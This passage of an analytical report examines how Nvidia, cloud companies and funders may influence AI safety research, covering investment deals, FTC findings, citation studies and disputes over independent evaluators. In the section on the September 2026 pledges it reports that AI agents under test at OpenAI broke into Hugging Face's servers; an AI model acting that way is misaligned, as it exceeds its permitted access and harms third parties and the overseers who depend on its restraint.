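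In return, OpenAI will fill the guaranteed 4.25 gigawatts with Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. The first capacity should open in 2028. Each guarantee can last 20 years from the start of its lease, but ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia therefore has a long-term interest in OpenAI's solvency, in addition to its shares in the company. A safety scandal, a strict new law or anything else that seriously hurt OpenAI's income could cost Nvidia money through both the guarantees and the shares.

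Anthropic had not used Nvidia hardware on a large scale before November 2025, when it agreed to start with 1 gigawatt of computing capacity. Nvidia said at the time that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A year later, Mint still listed Anthropic and OpenAI among Nvidia's holdings.

Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI, a much smaller company, in 2024. It released its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, and anyone can download it. Nvidia had already invested $800 million and was discussing whether to invest more, supply more chips or buy the company, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). One option was to hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, which could avoid a long review by competition regulators. The US Justice Department was already investigating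 whether Nvidia had structured an earlier deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid such a review. The talks with Reflection were at an early stage, and in mid-November Mint still described the startup as one of Nvidia's investments.

In AMD's arrangement with OpenAI, by contrast, the customer gets shares in the supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Under the terms announced then, OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of them $600. At that price the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

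An AI lab with such warrants has a new reason to want chip sales to keep growing. If OpenAI's researchers concluded that governments should limit the size of training runs, the warrants would give the company a commercial reason to disagree, in addition to the one it already had.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open AI models. It hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Safety researchers who study open models often download them there. On 2 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, citing Nvidia's regulatory filing, reports that Nvidia will pay shareholders about $11.9 billion and has set aside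 up to $1 billion in shares to keep Hugging Face's employees.

The purchase had not closed by 4 December. Nvidia still needed regulators' approval and was aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The plan remained in place after Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and rejoined the company on 1 December.

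Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that he turned down a $500 million minority investment from Nvidia in 2025. A year later he approached Nvidia himself and agreed to sell it the whole company. In an interview reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, he said Hugging Face needed more resources, scale and visibility. He may have concluded that a well-funded open platform would spread power more widely than a small independent one.

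Nvidia has committed to keeping Hugging Face open and to supporting other companies' chips. If it keeps its word, a researcher who uses AMD hardware should notice no difference, but neither EconoTimes nor International Business Times describes any way for users to enforce the commitment. The commitment also covers model evaluation less well than hardware. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Huang has suggested that Nvidia can help improve the platform's model evaluation. Nvidia would then own the platform where many people look for tests of its own models and its competitors' models.

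### What cloud companies obtained from OpenAI and Anthropic

The contracts behind most of these deals are private. The best evidence of what such contracts contain comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, according to *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

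The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is about cloud companies, two of which are also chip makers. It often refers only to "at least one" partnership because the staff had to protect trade secrets.

The investors had some say in the labs' affairs. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until giving it up in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

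Some contracts limited which cloud providers the labs could use or when they could release models. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies renewed that arrangement in 2023. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on the investor's cloud.

The labs also promised to spend a large part of the money with the companies that had invested it.

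| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Publicly reported spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. The staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company had claimed publicly that one team decided on investments and another on spending commitments. The staff found internal documents suggesting that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that if its partner lab ran out of money, it could rent the same machines to someone else.

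The investors got much more information than shareholders normally do. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends. Others had access to model specifications and development methods, and in more than one partnership the investor had access to core technology. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The staff also quote a 2023 interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

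The FTC staff studied competition, not safety, and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The companies' documents run only to September 2024, so some terms will have changed. Nvidia may have obtained similar rights from SSI, or fewer, since a chip maker that doesn't run the lab's models needs them less.

### How a stake could reach safety research

An investor with a board seat or a right to advance notice could learn about a dangerous test result before regulators do. It could then push for a milder description of the result or for launching the model on schedule. FTC staff documented such rights in cloud companies' contracts, but they describe no case in which a cloud company used them to change safety work. Pressure of this kind would probably leave few written records, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that it never happened.

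Nadella's remark points to a problem unrelated to persuasion. If a lab stopped developing a model because its researchers thought it too dangerous, an investor with the rights to the model and the methods behind it could continue developing it without them. This is hypothetical, but it means that a lab's promise to pause may be less effective than it appears unless its investors have made the same promise.

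A stake could also put pressure on a lab to earn money. A lab that has committed billions to compute must pay even if safety testing delays its next model. An investor that also gets a share of revenue loses income during any delay. If the contract requires new models to reach the investor's cloud as early as the lab's own service, the lab could find it harder to try a model on a small group first, unless the contract makes an exception for safety.

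These obligations are on record, but none of the accounts of these deals describes a lab that cut short its safety research because an investor wanted revenue. Such a case would be hard to recognise even from inside the company, because managers who know what they owe could cut the research without an investor asking. The lab would also face much of this pressure if it had borrowed the money from a bank or signed a large rental contract, so the investor's stake may account for only a small part of it.

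The best evidence of investors' influence on labs concerns the choice of hardware. SSI moved towards Nvidia's chips when Nvidia invested in it, OpenAI agreed to fill the Ohio data centres with Nvidia's systems, and the FTC staff found that at least one cloud company wanted its partnership to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. These cases show that investors can change which chips labs use for their experiments, but they don't show any change in the results.

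For most safety questions, the make of chip shouldn't matter. A model that deceives its users on Google's chips will presumably do so on Nvidia's. Moving to Nvidia's chips could even help outsiders, because most academics use Nvidia's hardware and could rerun SSI's experiments more easily if SSI published them. The risk, as with compute grants, is that research drifts towards methods that need a lot of compute.

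The last route is future funding, since AI labs raise money repeatedly. By Mint's account, Nvidia has backed nearly 350 startups in three years. When Huang left in November 2026, founders and venture capitalists worried that Nvidia would invest less, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, promised to make more careful decisions. Their worry is good evidence that startups depend on Nvidia's willingness to invest again. Like an academic who hopes for a second compute grant, a startup might avoid publishing work that could offend Nvidia. No startup in these accounts has said it held back such work, though a startup that had done so would be unlikely to say so.

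### One investor or several

Companies that take money from suppliers can point out that they often have several such investors. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and all want to sell it chips or compute. If one of them pressed Anthropic to suppress a safety finding, Anthropic could refuse and rely on the other two.

If a lab gets a third of its compute from each of three suppliers and one withdraws, its experiments take one and a half times as long, whereas losing a sole supplier would stop them entirely. Rival investors may also watch one another, since each would gain if a competitor's interference became public. On this argument, Anthropic is freer with three suppliers among its shareholders than it would be with only one, and the non-voting shares that Amazon and Google held increase that freedom.

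SSI is closer to having one supplier. The other investors named in its announcement are investment firms, which don't sell chips, so they can't replace Nvidia's hardware if the two companies fall out. SSI could go back to Google, but that would take time and money. FTC staff warn that contracts and technical barriers can make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers. A lab with three suppliers faces the same difficulty if it has written its most important code for only one of them, so a long list of investors can make a lab look more independent than it is.

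Having several investors also helps only when their interests differ. Amazon, Google and Nvidia each want Anthropic to buy their own chips, so Anthropic can play them off against each other when it chooses a supplier. But all three sell compute, so none is likely to favour limits on training runs or a lab's decision to grow more slowly.

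## Statistical studies of AI researchers' careers and papers

Several groups have used databases of papers, which list authors, employers, funders and citations, to look for patterns in how industry ties relate to research. They compare people and papers that have company ties with those that don't. Individual appointments and contracts, however well documented, can't show whether such ties change research in general.

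Most of these studies group all technology companies together, so their results reflect Google and Microsoft more than chip makers. They also rely heavily on citations, which measure how much attention a paper gets but don't show whether anyone influenced its conclusions.

### Who leaves universities for companies

The 2021 study *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* matched academics who moved to industry with academics who stayed. It draws on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and follows 60,701 researchers who published over at least five years. About 8% of them started in universities and later worked mainly for companies.

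The study estimates how likely an academic was to leave for industry in any given year. Academics who had recently published on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which needs large amounts of data and computing power, were about 76% more likely to leave than others of the same seniority, gender and field. Adjusting also for citations, number of papers and co-authors reduces the difference to about 19%. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from deep learning researchers being well cited. Companies favoured academics who wrote fewer papers and had more citations.

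Companies also recruited heavily from elite universities. A quarter of all job moves by AI researchers at the five top-ranked institutions were into industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) later cited this figure as a quarter of the researchers rather than a quarter of their job moves, which would be a much larger loss.

This is good evidence of selection, since companies hired people who were already prominent and used methods that suited the companies. It is harder to explain why academics with more company co-authors were slightly less likely to leave once the study adjusts for output and citations. The study suggests that companies may prefer people who do basic research. Another possibility is that professors who can already get data and compute through their co-authors have less reason to leave.

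The study isn't much help with dual appointments because it assigns each researcher one employer a year, the one listed on most of their papers from that year. Sanja Fidler ran Nvidia's Toronto lab while keeping her professorship, so this method could count her as an academic or as a company researcher, depending on which affiliation she listed. The results describe people who left universities and largely omit the part-time ties that matter most for the independence of university research.

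When AI professors leave US universities, their departures can also affect the people left behind. Zhao Jin presented research on these departures at a Stanford workshop in 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports Jin's view that they had grown exponentially since 2010 and would reduce the number of future AI entrepreneurs. Jin's paper with Gofman links them to less entrepreneurship in the departments that lost professors. Showing that the departures caused the decline requires ruling out other problems, such as a shrinking budget, that might drive away both professors and enterprising students. The finding concerns startups and bears on safety research only indirectly, in that a department with fewer AI professors has fewer people who could check a company's claims.

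About 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry, according to a 2023 study by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, cited in Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). If the prospect of a company job influences which topics students choose, it could therefore affect most AI doctoral students.

### Citations after a move

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* compares researchers who moved to industry with matched colleagues who did not, using each researcher's percentile rank by citations received that year. This comparison gives the best available estimate of how moving to industry affects a researcher's standing. Before the move, the two groups were within two percentile points of each other, so the matching worked reasonably well. Afterwards, the movers ranked about 5 points higher.

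The advantage didn't last. In a version of the analysis that lets the effect change over time, the gap between movers and stayers after *t* years is roughly

gap = 8.0 − 0.7*t* percentile points,

which reaches zero after about 11 years.

A company can give its researchers more compute, strong colleagues and a publicity department, any of which could raise their citations. It can also hire people whose best work is about to appear. An employer may hear about a promising unpublished result in an interview, which matching on past citations can't capture. The researcher's rank would then have risen wherever she worked.

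Selective publication could also produce some of the gap. Researchers who spent their whole careers in companies published fewer papers than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper. The study suggests that company researchers may write up only the work they expect to have an impact, and that companies' internal review may filter out more work. If a company holds back dull or awkward results, its average paper will look better even if its research is no better.

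The study leaves open whether the movers changed their topics.

### Papers that companies paid for

Funding data measure corporate sponsorship of research more directly than employment data do. Gnewuch and Ruas sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by their acknowledged funders. Companies funded just under 10% of them. The yearly share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

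| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The study's best-known result is misleading because the threshold for high citation impact differed between groups of papers. The study reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers, for example 570 ÷ 4,801 ≈ 12% for company-funded papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The threshold rises as a group gets bigger, so a large group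 gets a lower percentage even if its papers are just as well cited.

The medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median paper funded by public or nonprofit money. But funding type explains only about 1.8% of the variance in citations, which is the square of the reported correlation of 0.133, although the paper gives the share as 13.3%.

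Company-funded papers may attract citations because they are better, had more compute, or have better-known authors, since companies tend to support people with established reputations. Some of the papers also introduce tools. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, the widely used machine-learning software that came out of Meta. A scientist can cite PyTorch because her code runs on it without adopting Meta's views. Using citations to measure influence over ideas would require separating citations of a paper's tools from citations of its arguments.

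The paper's full title also describes company-funded work as more insular and more biased towards recent research, but the evidence for both is thin. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but papers in each of the other two groups showed an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. The works that company-funded papers cited were 4.79 years old on average, against 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks.

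Acknowledgements are also an imperfect record of funding. A paper written entirely by a company's staff may list no funder, because a salary isn't a grant, and would then be counted as unfunded. A compute grant counts only if the authors mention it and the database records it. Nvidia is one of the funders in the data, but the main comparisons group it with the other companies.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla examined papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, the study found that 59% of these papers had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. A paper with six authors would count if only one had such a tie, so the figure measures how common the ties are among these papers but gives little indication of how strong they are.

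### Narrower topics

Klinger and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper that AI research was narrowing, and that papers with company authors concentrated on fewer tasks and methods. According to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, this earlier work showed that universities and companies study different things but didn't examine how researchers' career moves contribute to the difference.

Houssard looked for the same pattern in about 9,250 AI papers on computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems, all with publicly available code. University teams with no company authors wrote about 80% of the papers, mixed teams 15.5% and company teams 5%.

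Houssard measures the variety of topics with Shannon entropy, which is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of papers on each topic and the sum runs over all topics. A group whose papers are spread evenly over many topics scores high. For example, a group that divides its papers equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A group that devotes 70% of its papers to one topic and 10% to each of the others has an entropy of about 1.36. Because a bigger group will cover more topics by chance, Houssard repeatedly drew random samples of equal size from each group and averaged the results.

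University papers covered a wider range of topics in all four areas. Papers with at least one company author also combined topics in more conventional ways. Teams with both university and company authors chose topics similar to those of company teams. Houssard concludes that including a company author aligns a paper with industry's interests.

This conclusion goes further than the data allow. The study compares different papers by different people, and an academic who already works on a topic that interests companies is more likely to find a co-author at one. That selection alone could make mixed teams resemble company teams. A better test would compare papers that the same academic wrote with and without company co-authors in the same few years. If her topics were narrower only in the joint papers, the collaboration probably narrowed them there, though it perhaps did not change her interests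 lastingly.

Papers with company involvement were also less often formally published. About 23% of the university teams' papers had gone from preprint (a version posted online before peer review) to full publication, compared with 14% for mixed teams and 5% for company teams. Company papers in this sample had therefore passed peer review less often. This is not evidence of suppression, because anyone could already read the preprints.

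Papers by university teams had more citations than papers by company teams, and papers by mixed teams had the most. This conflicts with the common claim that industry research is cited more. Differences in sampling may explain the conflict, since a sample from all kinds of companies will differ greatly from a sample from a few famous labs.

In the study, CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors, made up about 5% of the programming languages recorded in mixed teams' projects. Houssard attributes the use of such costly technology to the presence of industry. But the figure was about 3% for both university and company teams, so company authors alone can't explain the higher share in mixed teams. The count also can't measure how much researchers depend on Nvidia, because most AI code in Python can run on Nvidia's chips without containing any CUDA of its own.

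University researchers may follow companies' choice of methods even when the two don't write papers together. According to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, deep learning was at first more common in company research, and universities later caught up. Companies may have encouraged this shift through jobs, tools and money. But deep learning also worked far better than its rivals on many tasks, so academics would have had good reason to adopt it without company influence.

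### Which safety topics companies and universities study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closest to measuring safety research itself. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

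By these counts, safety made up a larger share of the companies' work than of the universities'. The universities published 795 papers on safety or reliability and the companies 383, but the universities published more than two and a half times as many papers on generative AI overall. But the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Their attention to bias and ethics faded, and by the end of the period only academics were studying these subjects much.

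Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain the pattern. A company that published research on how often its chatbot invents facts, manipulates users or reproduces copyrighted text could give evidence to people who want to sue it. Alignment research carries less of this risk and can improve the product, since customers want models that follow instructions.

AI labs do have incentives to publish mostly on alignment, but their researchers' own interests could also explain the pattern. Many safety researchers believe that alignment is the most important problem in the field, and some of them joined AI labs to work on it. A lab staffed by such researchers would publish mostly on alignment even if its lawyers had no influence.

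The universities' record also counts against the commercial explanation. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for the neglect, university researchers, who have no product to defend, should have studied these subjects much more than company researchers did.

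Lack of data may be one reason they didn't. Companies can see how millions of people use their models, and academics mostly can't. Companies would then be influencing research through control of data, without grants or jobs. Cost may be another reason. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, which is often the only way to study harms such as manipulation. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of funding. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

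Several junior researchers said advisers discouraged work with human participants, and researchers with technical backgrounds valued such work less than social scientists did. These pressures would steer young academics away from studying how AI affects people, whether or not their departments had company money.

Some interviewees were nonetheless worried about industry. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that labs have business reasons to make their models look robust, and that people trust the labs' research too readily because they assume the labs have the best scientists. The interviews are useful as a record of what people in the field fear, but they can't show how often the fear is justified, particularly as only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry.

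The topic counts have weaknesses that affect the comparison between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's risks and test results. A lab that reports its tests for persuasion or medical errors there would appear to have ignored them. Company research has also changed since March 2025, and Bo and colleagues note that labs have recently begun to publish more on how people use their models.

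The most serious weakness is that three of the six universities, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington, have their own links to Nvidia through fellowships, research centres or professors with company jobs. Strauss and colleagues give each author a single affiliation, so a professor with two employers is counted under only one. The study compares people who sign as company staff with people who sign as academics. If ties to industry had already changed what university researchers study, the two groups would look more alike, and the comparison would understate the effect of those ties.

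Charitable foundations paid for the study by Strauss and colleagues, and one of its four authors, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with the publisher O'Reilly Media. Publishers have a commercial interest in copyright, which is one of the subjects the study says AI companies neglect. This isn't a reason to dismiss the study's counts, which other researchers could check against the same papers, but readers would want to know about a similar tie to a chip maker.

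Company research also gets more attention. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 119,845 citations to about 1,500 company papers on generative AI, and 78,858 to about 3,600 university papers. That is roughly 78 citations per company paper and 22 per university paper. Averages like these depend heavily on a few famous papers, and the companies in the sample include the makers of the best-known models. Still, when companies ignore a topic, the most widely read researchers in the field are not working on it.

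### Ties that the databases miss

Social media research gives some idea of how many ties such databases could be missing. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found that about half of the social media papers they checked had recent industry ties that the journals' rules would require authors to disclose. They had to search for these ties themselves rather than rely on the papers' statements. The rate in AI safety may differ, but AI researchers have at least as many opportunities to work with companies.

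Studies that miss some company ties usually underestimate the effect of those ties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 papers have company ties, and that 40% of these avoid a sensitive topic, compared with 20% of the untied papers. The true gap is 20 percentage points. If only half of the tied papers disclose their ties, the group that appears untied contains 50 papers without ties and 25 with hidden ties. Of these 75 papers, 20 avoid the topic (10 with hidden ties and 10 without), or about 27%. The measured gap is therefore about 13 points.

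This calculation assumes that authors who disclose are like those who don't. If authors with the strongest ties are the most likely to hide them, the measured gap will be smaller still. But if authors mainly disclose the large grants that matter and forget the trivial ones, the data may capture most of the real effect.

### Testing the effect of a chip maker's money

None of the studies described here examines chip makers separately, and none tracks researchers' safety work before and after they form a corporate tie. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* suggests part of a method for tracking such changes: comparing the content of researchers' papers before and after they join a company with those of colleagues who stay in universities.

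For chip makers, the study would start with a list of professors who had taken a job, grant or fellowship from Nvidia or one of its rivals, and the date each tie began. It would match each professor with a colleague who had no such tie. People who didn't know which group an author belonged to would then read all the papers from, say, the three years before and the three years after that date, and record whether each paper was about safety, how much compute it used and what it concluded.

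Given Nvidia's interests, the changes to look for would be more safety research that uses a lot of compute and less research on limiting the size of training runs.

Looking separately at each of the three years before the tie would be important. If the professors were already shifting towards compute-heavy work while their matched colleagues weren't, the tie probably came after the change. If the two groups followed similar trends until the appointment and then diverged, influence would be the more likely explanation.

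The main obstacle is the small number of professors with well-documented ties. Suppose that safety papers fall from 12% to 8% of these professors' papers after the tie, while their colleagues' share stays at 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual level of statistical significance, the study would need about 1,900 papers in each of four groups (tied professors and their colleagues, before and after). At eight papers a year each, that means about 80 professors with ties to chip makers. This rough estimate treats every paper as independent, and a real study might need more professors, since one professor's papers tend to resemble each other. Only a handful of professors have well-documented Nvidia jobs, and few of them work on safety. A convincing study would therefore need companies or universities to release fuller records of these ties.

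Nvidia's compute grant to UK safety researchers could offer a better way to study how a company's support affects research. If reviewers score the applications and fund every project above a certain mark, applicants just above the mark will be much like those just below it, so differences in their later work would be good evidence of the grant's effect. This would work only if the reviewers kept their scores and let independent researchers use them.

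Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of a tie to Nvidia, because the winners also get a great deal of compute, and scientists with more compute will run bigger experiments whoever provides it. A study would also have to follow safety researchers who received a similar amount of compute from a public programme.

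## Disputes between safety researchers and the companies or funders they depend on

When researchers and a company argue in public, each side has a reason to explain itself. These disputes reveal some of what publication databases can't show, such as what a manager cut from a draft or which evaluator lost access after a disagreement. The most detailed accounts date from September to November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the organisations that were going to inspect them from the inside. Two older disputes raised many of the same issues.

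### Google in 2020 and FrontierMath in 2024

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. She and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her.

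Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors hadn't allowed the usual two weeks for internal review. Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers much faster. The paper still came out in March 2021, because its university authors didn't need Google's permission. According to a note in the paper, seven people wrote it and some had to remove their names because of their employer.

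Reuters reported that December that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", and that for at least three papers, managers had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. This dispute alone could be about the quality of one paper, but instructions about tone are hard to explain as quality control. They are good evidence that, in at least some cases, Google used its power to approve or block its researchers' publications to protect its image.

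The dispute over FrontierMath was about disclosure. Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding only after that announcement.

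Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. It had promised orally not to train on them, and no one has shown that it broke this promise. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, which shows it was willing to publish a figure much less flattering to its sponsor than OpenAI's own. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was dishonest, because OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably used more compute.

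### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that Nvidia later agreed to buy. The attack made it harder for AI labs to ask the public to trust their own safety claims. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Amodei said the evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised its own evaluators "editorial independence".

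On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic decided to pay Accenture directly because it considered the work urgent. In the same announcement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

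Also on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, AI labs should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings. The joint business group that Accenture already ran with Anthropic appears to break the condition on other business. Accenture's pay may meet the letter's standard, since nobody has reported that Anthropic pays more for favourable findings.

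Accenture as a whole doesn't need Anthropic's money. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Faculty is much smaller, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping such a client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe could reduce its sales elsewhere.

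Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic for this work, though it would still depend on AI labs as a group.

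### The negotiations over publication

Amodei's promise about editorial control soon met resistance, some of it from his own company. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters investigation, which The Indian Express reproduced in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

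Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

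Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. The contract is better evidence than the two anonymous accounts, whose sources may have taken part in the negotiations and had reasons to pressure the labs. The contract's wording doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's denial. A lab that can decide what counts as confidential has considerable control over a report, even if it has no right to approve the rest.

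One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. The article appeared on 13 October, so its publication can't have caused the change, although reporters' questions might have. Evaluators also had some bargaining power, because Amodei had made a public promise and few organisations had the skills to help him keep it.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms under which six METR researchers now work inside the company, using its hardware and office space. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-level system in which Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights.

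| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact passages, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

The first level works like a probation period. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and afterwards Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. A company can reasonably be careful with people it doesn't yet know, but an evaluator that hopes to move up has the most reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its reports.

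METR's access also has limits. Its staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture (basic design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal check, where the risk justifies it. METR must also keep the embedded team's work from its other staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This protects trade secrets but means fewer colleagues can check the team's judgment.

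Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep giving it access.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In the same post, it mentions early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. If that happens and Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, an evaluator of Anthropic would belong to a company that owns part of Anthropic.

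Hugging Face would still hold no equity in Anthropic, so the arrangement could satisfy the wording of the standard while defeating its purpose. The researchers' letter wouldn't settle the question either, because people could disagree about whether a chip maker that also publishes AI models counts as an AI lab. The talks were at an early stage. A contract could keep Nvidia's managers away from the evaluation, but it would be harder to keep Hugging Face's staff from knowing who owned the company.

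### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack from outside. The dispute concerned how freely a lab's staff can talk to the people who evaluate it.

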